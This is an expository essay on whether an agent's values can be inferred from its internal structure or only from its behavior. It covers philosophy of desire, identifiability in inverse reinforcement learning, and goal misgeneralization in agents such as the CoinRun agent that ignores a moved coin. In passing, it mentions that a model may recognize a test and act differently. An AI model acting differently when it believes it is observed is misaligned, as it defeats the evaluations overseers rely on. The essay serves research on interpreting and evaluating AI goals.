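# Can an agent's values be read from its static structure, or only from its behavior?

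## What it means to read values from structure or from behavior

An agent's values are the things it favors for their own sake or steers toward across varied situations. People usually infer them from the agent's behavior, including anything it says. But behavior comes from an agent's surroundings together with its internal structure, such as the wiring of a brain or the numbers inside an artificial neural network. An observer might therefore hope to read the values from the structure itself, without waiting for the agent to act. Neuroscientists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried both approaches. They disagree about how much each can reveal, partly because they disagree about what a value is.

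*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese to show that the same behavior can fit several goals. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or only an end to its hunger. All of these wants would take it along the same path, so an observer can tell them apart only if someone changes the situation, for instance by feeding the mouse beforehand or replacing the cheese with a yellow sponge.

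Now suppose an anatomist slices the mouse's brain and traces every cell. Something in that tissue made the mouse turn left instead of right, but the cells aren't labeled. Before calling a group of cells a desire for cheese, the anatomist needs to know what those cells do in a living mouse, or have a theory for working it out.

### Connectomes, weights and activations

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or junctions, through which they signal to one another. It records static structure, meaning an agent's parts and their connections at one moment, without their activity.

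An artificial neural network also has a static structure. It is a program built from many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own. The architecture is the plan of which units feed which. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and after that they stay the same for every input. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass, and the numbers that the units produce during it are called activations. Activations change with each input, so they are part of the network's operation, not its static structure.

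A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. A mouse's policy would cover every turn it might take in every maze. A language model is a network that continues text. Its situation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse through computer-generated mazes. Other researchers had trained it on mazes in which the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner, so its training did not distinguish between going to the cheese and going to that corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

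### Three accounts of what a value is

On the causal account, a value is an internal state that helps cause action. Donald Davidson, in the 1963 essay that opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), analyzes acting for a reason into two parts. The agent has a "pro attitude" toward actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Together, the attitude and the belief cause the action. Pro attitudes include moral principles, lifelong tastes and passing whims. Davidson's example is a man who has a yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be worth doing.

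Davidson argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action, because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. For example, a hungry mouse may run to the cheese ahead of it because a noise behind it scared it, not because it was hungry. On this account, what moved the mouse is a fact about what happened inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard accordingly connect the search for goals in a model's internals with Davidson's kind of belief-desire psychology.

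Davidson expected much less from looking inside than this might suggest. In "The Material Mind" (1973), he imagined an artificial man called Art, physically indistinguishable from a human being, whose makers can explain each of his movements in terms of physics. Davidson accepted that each of Art's psychological events is also a physical event. But he denied that any physical description, however complicated, would pick out by law all and only the cases of a psychological kind, such as wanting a coffee with whipped cream. He compared this to the result in logic that a rich enough language, if consistent, can describe each of its true sentences one by one but contains no predicate that applies to exactly the true ones. His argument was only against strict laws. He allowed statistical generalizations that link the physical and the psychological, and a method for reading desires from brains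 could be useful even if it were only statistical.

In Daniel Dennett's account, an observer takes the intentional stance toward a system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do, typically because a description of its physics or design would be too complex to use. The mouse wants cheese in the sense that attributing this desire to it predicts its behavior well. The observer therefore looks for values in behavior across many situations, and internal structure matters only so far as it improves the predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that several interpretations can be equally valid on this view if each predicts well in its own context. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

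One definition they criticize measures how strongly behavior is directed at a goal by how well the hypothesis "this agent is optimizing for that goal" predicts the behavior. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and a mouse that always takes the uniquely best step toward the cheese scores highest. If there is no cheese, however, every path is equally good, so the measure can't distinguish aimless wandering from a search for cheese. The same problem arises if the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Behavior is therefore evidence of a goal only in environments where the agent could fail to reach it.

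A third account identifies a value with a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), this is the most widely held theory of desire. In its simplest form, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act to bring that thing about. Someone who craves a mango but will not go to the shop has the disposition without acting on it. This definition is too broad, because a woman who tends to stutter is disposed to bring about stuttering but does not want to stutter. Many philosophers therefore add belief to the definition, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The philosopher Dennis Stampe objects that a nervous tennis player's belief that a certain serve will end in a double fault may cause the player to serve that way, without any desire to double-fault. Some philosophers answer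 that the function of a desire is to produce its object, and that a belief about double faults does not have the function of producing them.

A disposition includes what an agent would do in situations that may never arise, so the agent's observed choices are only a sample of it. Economists have long disputed whether preferences are anything more than patterns of choice. A disposition depends on the agent's structure, as the fragility of a glass depends on its molecular bonds. On the dispositional account, one can therefore test the agent in many situations or try to work out from its structure what it would do in them.

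Other theories tie desire to pleasure, to judgments of what is good, or to attention. In Timothy Schroeder's view, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which in people and other animals involves the brain's dopamine system. On this view, a creature that could not move at all might still have desires, and an observer would never find them by watching its behavior.

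### Chalmers's proposal

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes to interpret AI systems in terms of their beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. His long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, in which a second system would take in the facts about an AI system's computation and print out the first system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then the judgment, with 80 percent confidence, that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move.

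Much interpretability research looks for concepts inside networks, but Chalmers argues that finding concepts is not enough to tell what a system believes or wants. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the network might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Finding whole propositions is not enough either, since a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may have one as its goal. Chalmers suggests that standing attitudes, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights, and that attitudes active at a given moment would be in the activations.

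Chalmers builds on a 1974 thought experiment by David Lewis, who asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man named Karl could work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier but gave his interpreter only behavior as evidence. He saw no conflict with his causal account of what desires are, because the interpreter's problem is how to find them out. Chalmers gives his interpreter far more than static structure. The interpreter gets relevant facts about the environment and the computational facts, which include architecture, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

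Reading an agent's values from its structure may also require knowing how it behaves and what surrounds it. To get from computation to attitudes, an interpreter needs a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. Most such theories use one or both of two principles. Under the information principle, a state represents cheese if it reliably occurs when cheese is present. Under the use principle, it represents cheese if it drives behavior directed at cheese. Both principles concern how a system interacts with its environment. The environment can also affect what a state is about, as when a mouse is aware only of seeking something yellow but is in fact seeking cheese. Chalmers concedes that nobody has a complete theory of this kind, and he expects the research program to take decades.

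Chalmers sets aside the separate question of whether an AI system has a mind by using less demanding notions, such as a sense of "goal" in which a thermostat has one. Elsewhere, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, where a system quasi-desires something if its behavior supports interpreting it as desiring that thing. This is again the observer's account of desire, used here to define a new word. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the word useful and notes that Chalmers stipulates its meaning without making a claim about what desires really are.

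Others doubt that internals should be the main evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* asks separately about internal representations and dispositions to act, and counts researchers' "perfect internal access" to language models as an advantage. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) reply that such access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding desires. Their clearest example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it, which means treating it as settled when deciding how to act. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the stakes and the evidence and observing what shifts, but a classifier that reads a network's activations is too coarse to do so. Friedman and Duede also borrow an analogy from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather.

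The analogy with bird flight supports studying behavior before structure, because a researcher who does not know what a system does is unlikely to recognize the parts that do it. It is a weaker argument about what the internals contain, because a network's weights very nearly determine how the network behaves, whereas a feather does not determine how a bird flies.

### Prediction, policy and purpose

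People who ask whether structure reveals values often confuse three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the maze network is at a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. Predicting its next action means saying which way it will turn. Recovering its policy means being able to say how likely it is to take each turn at any point in any maze. Saying what the policy is for means saying whether the network turns to reach the cheese, the corner, or one under some conditions and the other under the rest.

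Anyone who has an agent's network also has its policy, since one forward pass computes what the agent would do in a given situation. But no one can check every situation, and even a full table of the agent's actions would not state a purpose. Chalmers makes this point against the suggestion that computational facts are all the explanation anyone needs. He grants that an account of the algorithm may predict better than an account in terms of goals, but argues that it leaves out why the system acted and can miss generalizations that are easy to state in terms of goals.

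An animal turns the order around. Anyone can guess that a hungry mouse is after food, while nobody can write down its policy.

### Inspecting a structure and running a copy

A researcher who has a network's weights can study it in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to inspect the weights, for example by comparing them with those of other networks or by working out mathematically what some group of them computes. The other is to run a copy of the network on a maze or a question and see what it outputs. Running a copy uses the structure, as every action of the original does, but it is still observing behavior because the evidence it produces is a choice made in a particular situation.

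Whether someone is reading structure or behavior depends on whether they run the network, not on the tools they use. Working through a forward pass for one particular maze with pencil and paper would be running the network, while proving from the weights that it turns right in every maze of a certain type would be inspecting it. Reading activations falls in between, because it looks inside the network but finds only what a particular input brings out. The same distinction applies to brains. A computer simulation built from a connectome would be a copy of the brain, and its movements would be behavior. Art is a copy of this sort, and much of the evidence that he thinks and feels is that he acts like someone who does.

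Copies of an agent are much better experimental subjects than animals. A researcher can put a copy into situations that the original will never face, restart it from the same state many times, or change one part and run it again. Much of what people say they learned by "looking inside" a network comes from experiments like these.

### What the two kinds of structure leave out

For a language model, one can write down exactly how structure fixes behavior. Given a text x, a forward pass produces a score zᵢ for every token i that could come next. A sampling rule then turns scores into choices. In the common rule with a setting T, called temperature, the probability of token i is

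p(i | x) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens. The program draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The architecture and the weights fix every z, and the sampling rule does the rest. Together they determine the distribution of outputs for every possible input, apart from small rounding differences between computers. They do not determine which inputs will arrive. Instructions from the operator, saved notes and the results of web searches all count as input, and a model may act differently when they change.

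Two networks with the same architecture, weights and sampling rule have the same policy. A connectome does not fix an animal's behavior in this way, because it leaves out such things as the chemical state of the cells, so two animals with the same wiring diagram could behave differently in the same maze. Lewis said that working from complete knowledge of a person, Karl, was not a real-life task, but Chalmers observes that something close to such knowledge is available for AI systems.

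Failing to find a preference can mean different things in a connectome and in a network's weights. If researchers cannot find a preference in a connectome, the map may lack the facts that the preference depends on, or they may not know how to interpret the facts it has. If they cannot find one in a network's weights, the reason is usually that they do not know how to interpret the weights, that the content of the network's states depends on its environment, or that the network has no such preference. Even complete information does not guarantee an answer. Chalmers mentions the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. And since different structures can serve the same goal, which philosophers call multiple realizability, whatever marks a goal in one network may be absent from another.

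### A test of success

Although the accounts of value conflict with one another, a good attribution on any of them should help predict an agent's choices. This suggests a common test: a method reads a value if the value it attributes predicts the agent's choices in new situations better than prior expectations do.

Prior expectations are what a sensible person would predict without the method, from knowing what kind of agent this is and what it usually does. When an agent is already easy to predict, it is harder for a method to improve on these expectations. Concluding from a brain scan that a mouse wants food adds nothing, since everyone expected that, but using the scan to predict which of two unfamiliar foods this mouse would choose would add something. The prediction also has to be derived from the attributed value, because a copy of a network predicts the original perfectly without showing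 what the network's purpose is.

Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the maze network had to choose at some square between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4 percent of the time, which serves as the baseline. They then fitted a simple statistical model to three features of each maze: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the deciding square, and the number of steps from the deciding square to the cheese. On mazes held back from the fitting, the model was right 82.4 percent of the time. The straight-line distance from the deciding square to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, so the sight of cheese nearby seems to draw the network toward it. An attribution such as "it pursues cheese when cheese is close, and otherwise tends toward the corner"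 therefore beats the baseline, on evidence from behavior alone.

It passes on mazes like those used for fitting. New kinds of mazes would be a harder test and might distinguish goals that these mazes cannot. Two goals that lead to the same choice in every situation will always score the same. On Dennett's view, there is then no further question about which goal the agent has. Davidson's view allows that there may still be a fact about which goal caused the agent's choices, but predicting those choices won't settle it.

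## What behavior alone can establish in theory

A goal such as "cheese when it is close, otherwise the corner" fits most of the maze network's turns, but other goals might fit them just as well. How many other goals fit, and whether more observation would rule them out, are partly mathematical questions. To answer them, researchers imagine an observer with unlimited data on an agent's behavior and ask which goals are consistent with that data. A goal is identifiable if it would be the only one.

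### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Its designers supply a reward function, which scores each situation or action. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent act and looks for a reward function that its actions would maximize. Economists make a similar inference, called revealed preference, from people's choices. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposed the method both for teaching machines skilled behavior and for finding out what a natural system is optimizing.

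The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, such as the squares of a maze, and a set of actions. An agent that takes action a in state s moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), regardless of how it reached s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … in total. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total.

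Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and let R be the list of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's central result: a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states, P_π when the agent follows its policy π and P_a when it takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. The inequality therefore means that the agent never gains by taking action a once and then returning to its policy.

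An observer who knows the policy and the maze knows everything in this inequality except R, and many lists of rewards satisfy it. For example, if every reward is zero, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy. A mouse that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer another path to the one that leads to the cheese.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit the observed policy, one under which that policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to pick a reward, but it isn't evidence that the agent has that reward. Zero reward is a weak alternative, though, because it fits any behavior and so cannot predict new choices better than prior expectations do. Rewards that make the same definite predictions as the true one are a bigger problem.

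Some of these differ from the true reward only in their units. Amin and Singh show that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what an agent should do. Giving four states rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 leads to the same choices as giving them rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1.

### Reward shaping

Another, less obvious ambiguity appears in reward shaping, where engineers add extra rewards during training to help a program learn faster. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that some additions don't change the optimal policy. If Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the optimal policy the same.

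Suppose a mouse can move between two rooms, with cheese in the right-hand one. At each step it either stays or crosses, and it gets a reward of 1 if it ends the step in the right-hand room. Let γ = 0.5, Φ(left) = 4 and Φ(right) = 0.

| Step | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 | −2 |
| Left to right | 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −3 |
| Right to left | 0 | 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 | 2 |
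| Right to right | 1 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 |

The best plan under the new rewards is still to go right and stay there. The rewards look like those of a mouse that prefers the left-hand room, because from either room the step that ends on the left gives the larger immediate reward. But a mouse that starts on the right earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 by staying there, and 2 − 1 − 0.5 − … = 0 by crossing to the left and staying. A mouse that starts on the left earns −3 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = −2 by crossing to the right and staying, and −2 − 1 − 0.5 − … = −4 by never leaving. Going back and forth also earns less than settling on the right.

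The plan stays the same because the additions cancel along any path. Each step adds γΦ for the room the mouse enters, and the following step subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ for the starting room is left over, so every total from the left-hand room falls by 4 and every total from the right-hand room is unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of change to the rewards, apart from a positive rescaling, can alter the optimal policy in some environment.

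This ambiguity is often harmless for predicting the mouse, because both sets of rewards lead to the same plan however someone rearranges the doors. But it matters if someone reads the numbers as a list of what the mouse likes, or if the mouse becomes less patient. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the original rewards would send the mouse right and the new ones would send it left.

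### Noisy choices and new environments

An observer can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by changing the agent's surroundings. Each new environment adds inequalities that the true reward must satisfy. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely choose where each action leads needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward, up to its units, unless the agent is indifferent to everything. They suggest that a psychologist studying a mouse might have this freedom, because the psychologist builds the mazes. Their rewards attach to states and not to moves, which excludes the shaping terms from the start.

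An agent's mistakes can also help an observer infer its values. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies an agent that takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in state s and acting well afterwards, and λ sets how random the agent is. A language model picks its next token by the same rule, with scores in place of values. The agent's randomness shows how much more it values one action than another, whereas always taking the best action would show only which one it ranks first. If it turns toward the cheese nine times in ten, that turn must be worth about 2.2λ more to it than the alternative, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. Zero reward is no longer consistent with every behavior, because it would make the agent turn at random.

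Even so, one environment is not enough. For any such policy π, and for any values v(s) that someone cares to assign to the states, Cao and colleagues proved that exactly one reward function produces both:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next. The mouse with two rooms has four rewards to find, one for each action in each room. Its policy supplies only two independent numbers, the probability of crossing from each room, so two numbers remain free. The observer cannot tell whether the mouse likes a step for itself or for where it leads. Watching the same mouse with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, fixes the rewards up to a constant.

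### When the planner is unknown

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, either perfectly or with a known kind of noise. People do not plan in either of these ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat the agent's way of planning as a second unknown. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

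A mouse that always runs to the cheese may love cheese and plan perfectly, or it may hate cheese and plan as badly as possible, always taking the action that is worst for it. If a planner p and a reward R produce the policy π, then so do −p and −R, where −p does with any reward what p does with the negative of that reward, since (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The two mice would take the same turns in every maze, so observing them in new environments cannot show which one loves cheese.

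Two emptier explanations also fit π. The mouse may want nothing and have a planner that produces π from any reward. Or its only reward may be for doing what π prescribes, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. Every reward function fits every policy, because some planner will always produce that policy from that reward function.

When several theories fit the data, a scientist would normally prefer the simplest, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Reversing both signs adds very little to a program, so the cheese-hating mouse is about as simple as the cheese-loving one. The empty pairs are also nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair, because any program that produces a compatible pair can produce π by applying p to R, and a few more lines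 turn π into an empty pair.

They also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than this minimum, because it has to include every human bias at the right strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and even for the same person on different occasions, so the pair would contain information that is not in the behavior.

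This part of the case is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. Human behavior is complicated, and the shortest program for it may well contain something like human desires and human biases. In physics, too, anyone can write down an empty "law" that just lists everything that happens, yet physicists still use simplicity to choose between theories. The reversed signs are harder to dismiss, because reversing the signs of the right pair barely changes its length, and which version is shorter may depend on the programming language.

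The cheese-hating mouse hardly matters on Dennett's account of values, because taking the intentional stance means treating a system as more or less rational. It matters more on the causal account, because different things could be moving the two mice. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to help, since one mouse would want more cheese and the other would want it taken away. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show how bad a mistake could be. If a machine has no information about which reward function is a person's own, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss.

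### Assumptions about rationality

People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that behavior alone cannot supply them. The practical response is to choose some normative assumptions and build them in.

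The most common choice is noisy rationality, the assumption that an agent takes better options more often. It excludes the cheese-hating mouse, but it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone plans to be in bed by eleven but is still up at one every night, it implies that they want to be up at one. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, instead allowed for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. This works only to the extent that the list of biases is right.

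With a language model, as with a person, it can be hard to tell whether a behavior reflects a value or bad planning. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues told OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B to move through grids to a goal square. One grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves went toward it. The model may place some value on keys, or it may want only to reach the goal square and plan badly when a key is near. It also made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, probably because it was less able to solve them, not because it wanted to reach the goal less. Arghal and colleagues accept that experiments of the kind Amin and Singh describe can identify a goal in principle, but they think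 the assumptions behind those experiments are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

An observer who knows what an agent wants and that it plans perfectly may still fail to predict its choices, because they also depend on what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer in this case. They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects and chose whatever that model gave the highest expected utility. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their circumstances and the resulting utility in one environment, and wants to predict the agent's decisions in another.

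To connect the model with the data, they assume that the agent is grounded. This means that its model gives the correct probabilities for whatever follows from each decision in the environment where the observer watches it:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d.

Here V stands for all the variables, P_d for their real probabilities when the agent takes decision d, and P̂_d for their probabilities in the agent's model. Training by trial and error might well produce a grounded agent. But two agents can both be right about the environment they know and still disagree about one they have not encountered.

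In the paper's main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and the system tries to maximize the average outcome. Blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. There are five equally common, hidden types of patient. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The table shows what happens without the drug and what two possible internal models, A and B, predict with it. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then treatment 1.

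| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Outcomes without the drug | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the drug, both models predict exactly what happens, and a system with either model gives treatment 1. With the drug, a system with model A still gives treatment 1, because it expects an average outcome of 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0. A system with model B switches to treatment 0, because it expects 0.8 from treatment 0 and 0.4 from treatment 1. An observer can't determine which model the system has from patients without the drug, however much data they collect. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and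 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, and can differ for everyone else.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, meaning that no internal model that fits the data makes that decision the best. Their first theorem gives the exact condition. Let z be the value that the change imposes, here a blood pressure of 1, and let c be what the agent can see about the case. For each decision d, the data supply three numbers: r_d, the probability of z; q_d, the probability of c and z together; and m_d, the average utility when both hold. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

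m_d q_d / (q_d + 1 − r_d) > (m_d* q_d* + 1 − r_d*) / (q_d* + 1 − r_d*).

Given the data, the left side is the worst that d could be, and the right side is the best that d* could be. If the worst case for d is better than the best case for d*, the agent will not choose d*.

In the medical example, the system sees nothing about the patient beforehand, so both denominators equal 1. Types 1 and 4 do well on treatment 1, so its average is at least 0.4 even if it fails everyone else. Of these two types, only type 4 does well on treatment 0, which contributes 0.2, and the other three types could add at most 0.6, so treatment 0 averages at most 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is its value in model B. Conversely, treatment 0 is guaranteed an average of only 0.2, while treatment 1 could reach 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so the advantage of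 treatment 0 could be as low as −0.8. Because both bounds are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. With no data, both bounds would be −1, so the observations narrow the range a little.

The bounds loosen as the assumptions weaken. If the system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues its own notion of health rather than the outcome the hospital records. If a good recorded outcome counts as good for the system at least 90 percent of the time, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the two are related, both bounds return to −1 and the observer can predict nothing from the data. The same happens if the system learns that something about the patients has changed but the observer does not know how the system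 interprets the change.

One of Bellot and colleagues' results concerns a value, fairness. A decision is fair from the system's point of view if the system believes the result would have been just as good had the patient belonged to another group, such as another sex. They prove that behavior can never show that a system intends to be unfair in this sense, because there is always an internal model that fits the data and makes its decisions fair. Behavior also can't show that a system is close to fair.

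All of these are limits on predicting choices from data gathered elsewhere. A hospital that can run a copy of the system on simulated patients who take the second drug will see which treatment it chooses. The theorems matter most where nobody can run such a test, or where a model may recognize the test and act differently.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration that two goals can coincide throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event. No recording of the agent's play in those levels could have shown which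 goal it was pursuing, and the reward could not favor either one. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and still ran skillfully to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training reached the displaced coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent reached it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it had any interest in coins.

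The agent might have been heading for the wall beside which the coin used to be, rather than for the right-hand end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it to the right every time. The agent also had a critic, a component that estimated future reward and guided the training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Anyone who read the agent's values from the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

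Agents went for the coin much more reliably when its position was random in just 2 percent of training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Such levels would also help an observer identify a player's goal, because a player who wants the coin behaves differently in them from one who wants to reach the end.

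### What an observer can rule out

Behavior reveals an agent's policy in the situations the agent encounters. Cao and colleagues point out that if an agent visits a state repeatedly, the share of visits on which it takes each action approaches the true probability of that action. An observer can then predict what the agent will do in that state without a theory of its goals.

Behavior can also distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that has broken down. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a program's path through a small grid, one in which the program was heading for some square and one in which it was following a rule with no goal behind it. One program went to the square where the goal had been during training, although the goal had since moved. The comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that this program was pursuing a goal. The probability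 was about 0.07 for another program, which had memorized a single route and moved at random once it left that route.

An experiment can rule out a particular goal if we assume the agent is competent enough to pursue it. The agent that ran through the wall was not trying to stay at the wall, unless it was very bad at staying, and nothing else in its play suggested that it had trouble controlling its movement.

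Finally, Bellot and colleagues' theorem can let an observer rule out a decision in a situation the agent has never faced, if that situation resembles much of what the agent has already met. Suppose that 90 percent of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and that among them treatment 1 worked for 80 percent and treatment 0 for 50 percent. With the second drug, treatment 1 would work for at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of all patients. Treatment 0 would work for at most 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 percent plus the remaining 10 percent, or 55 percent. Treatment 1 would therefore be ahead by at least 17 points in every internal model that fits the data, so the system would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues also show that an agent grounded in several environments is easier to predict. These predictions hold for any grounded agent that chooses the option with the highest expected utility,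 whatever its internal structure.

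## What structure alone can establish in theory

Behavioral evidence covers only the situations in which someone has watched the agent. A network's weights, together with its architecture and sampling rule, determine its whole policy, including its responses to inputs it will never receive. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, therefore asks why researchers don't just train a program that takes in weights and outputs an interpretation.

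An agent's values are hard to read from its weights alone because many different sets of weights produce the same behavior, the weights do not determine what the network's inputs and outputs stand for, and working out what the weights imply can take too long to be feasible.

### Choices nobody has observed

Weights can reveal behavior that testing misses. Before a unit passes on its sum, it usually applies a fixed function to it. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. Suppose a robotic mouse has a light sensor with readings x between 0 and 1, and turns around whenever its network outputs 1. The network has three ReLU units and computes

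y = 500 relu(x − 0.503) − 1000 relu(x − 0.505) + 500 relu(x − 0.507).

The output is 1 at a reading of 0.505, but an experimenter who tests readings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 gets 0 every time and may conclude that the mouse never turns around. Someone who reads the weights can work out from the three thresholds that the output differs from 0 only between 0.503 and 0.507.

A finer set of tests would catch this mouse but not every mouse like it. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Finite Probes Suffice* that for any finite list of test inputs between 0 and 1, there are two different networks, each with three ReLU units, that give the same output on every input in the list. Two networks that agree on enough randomly chosen inputs will be close on average, but they can still differ on rare inputs.

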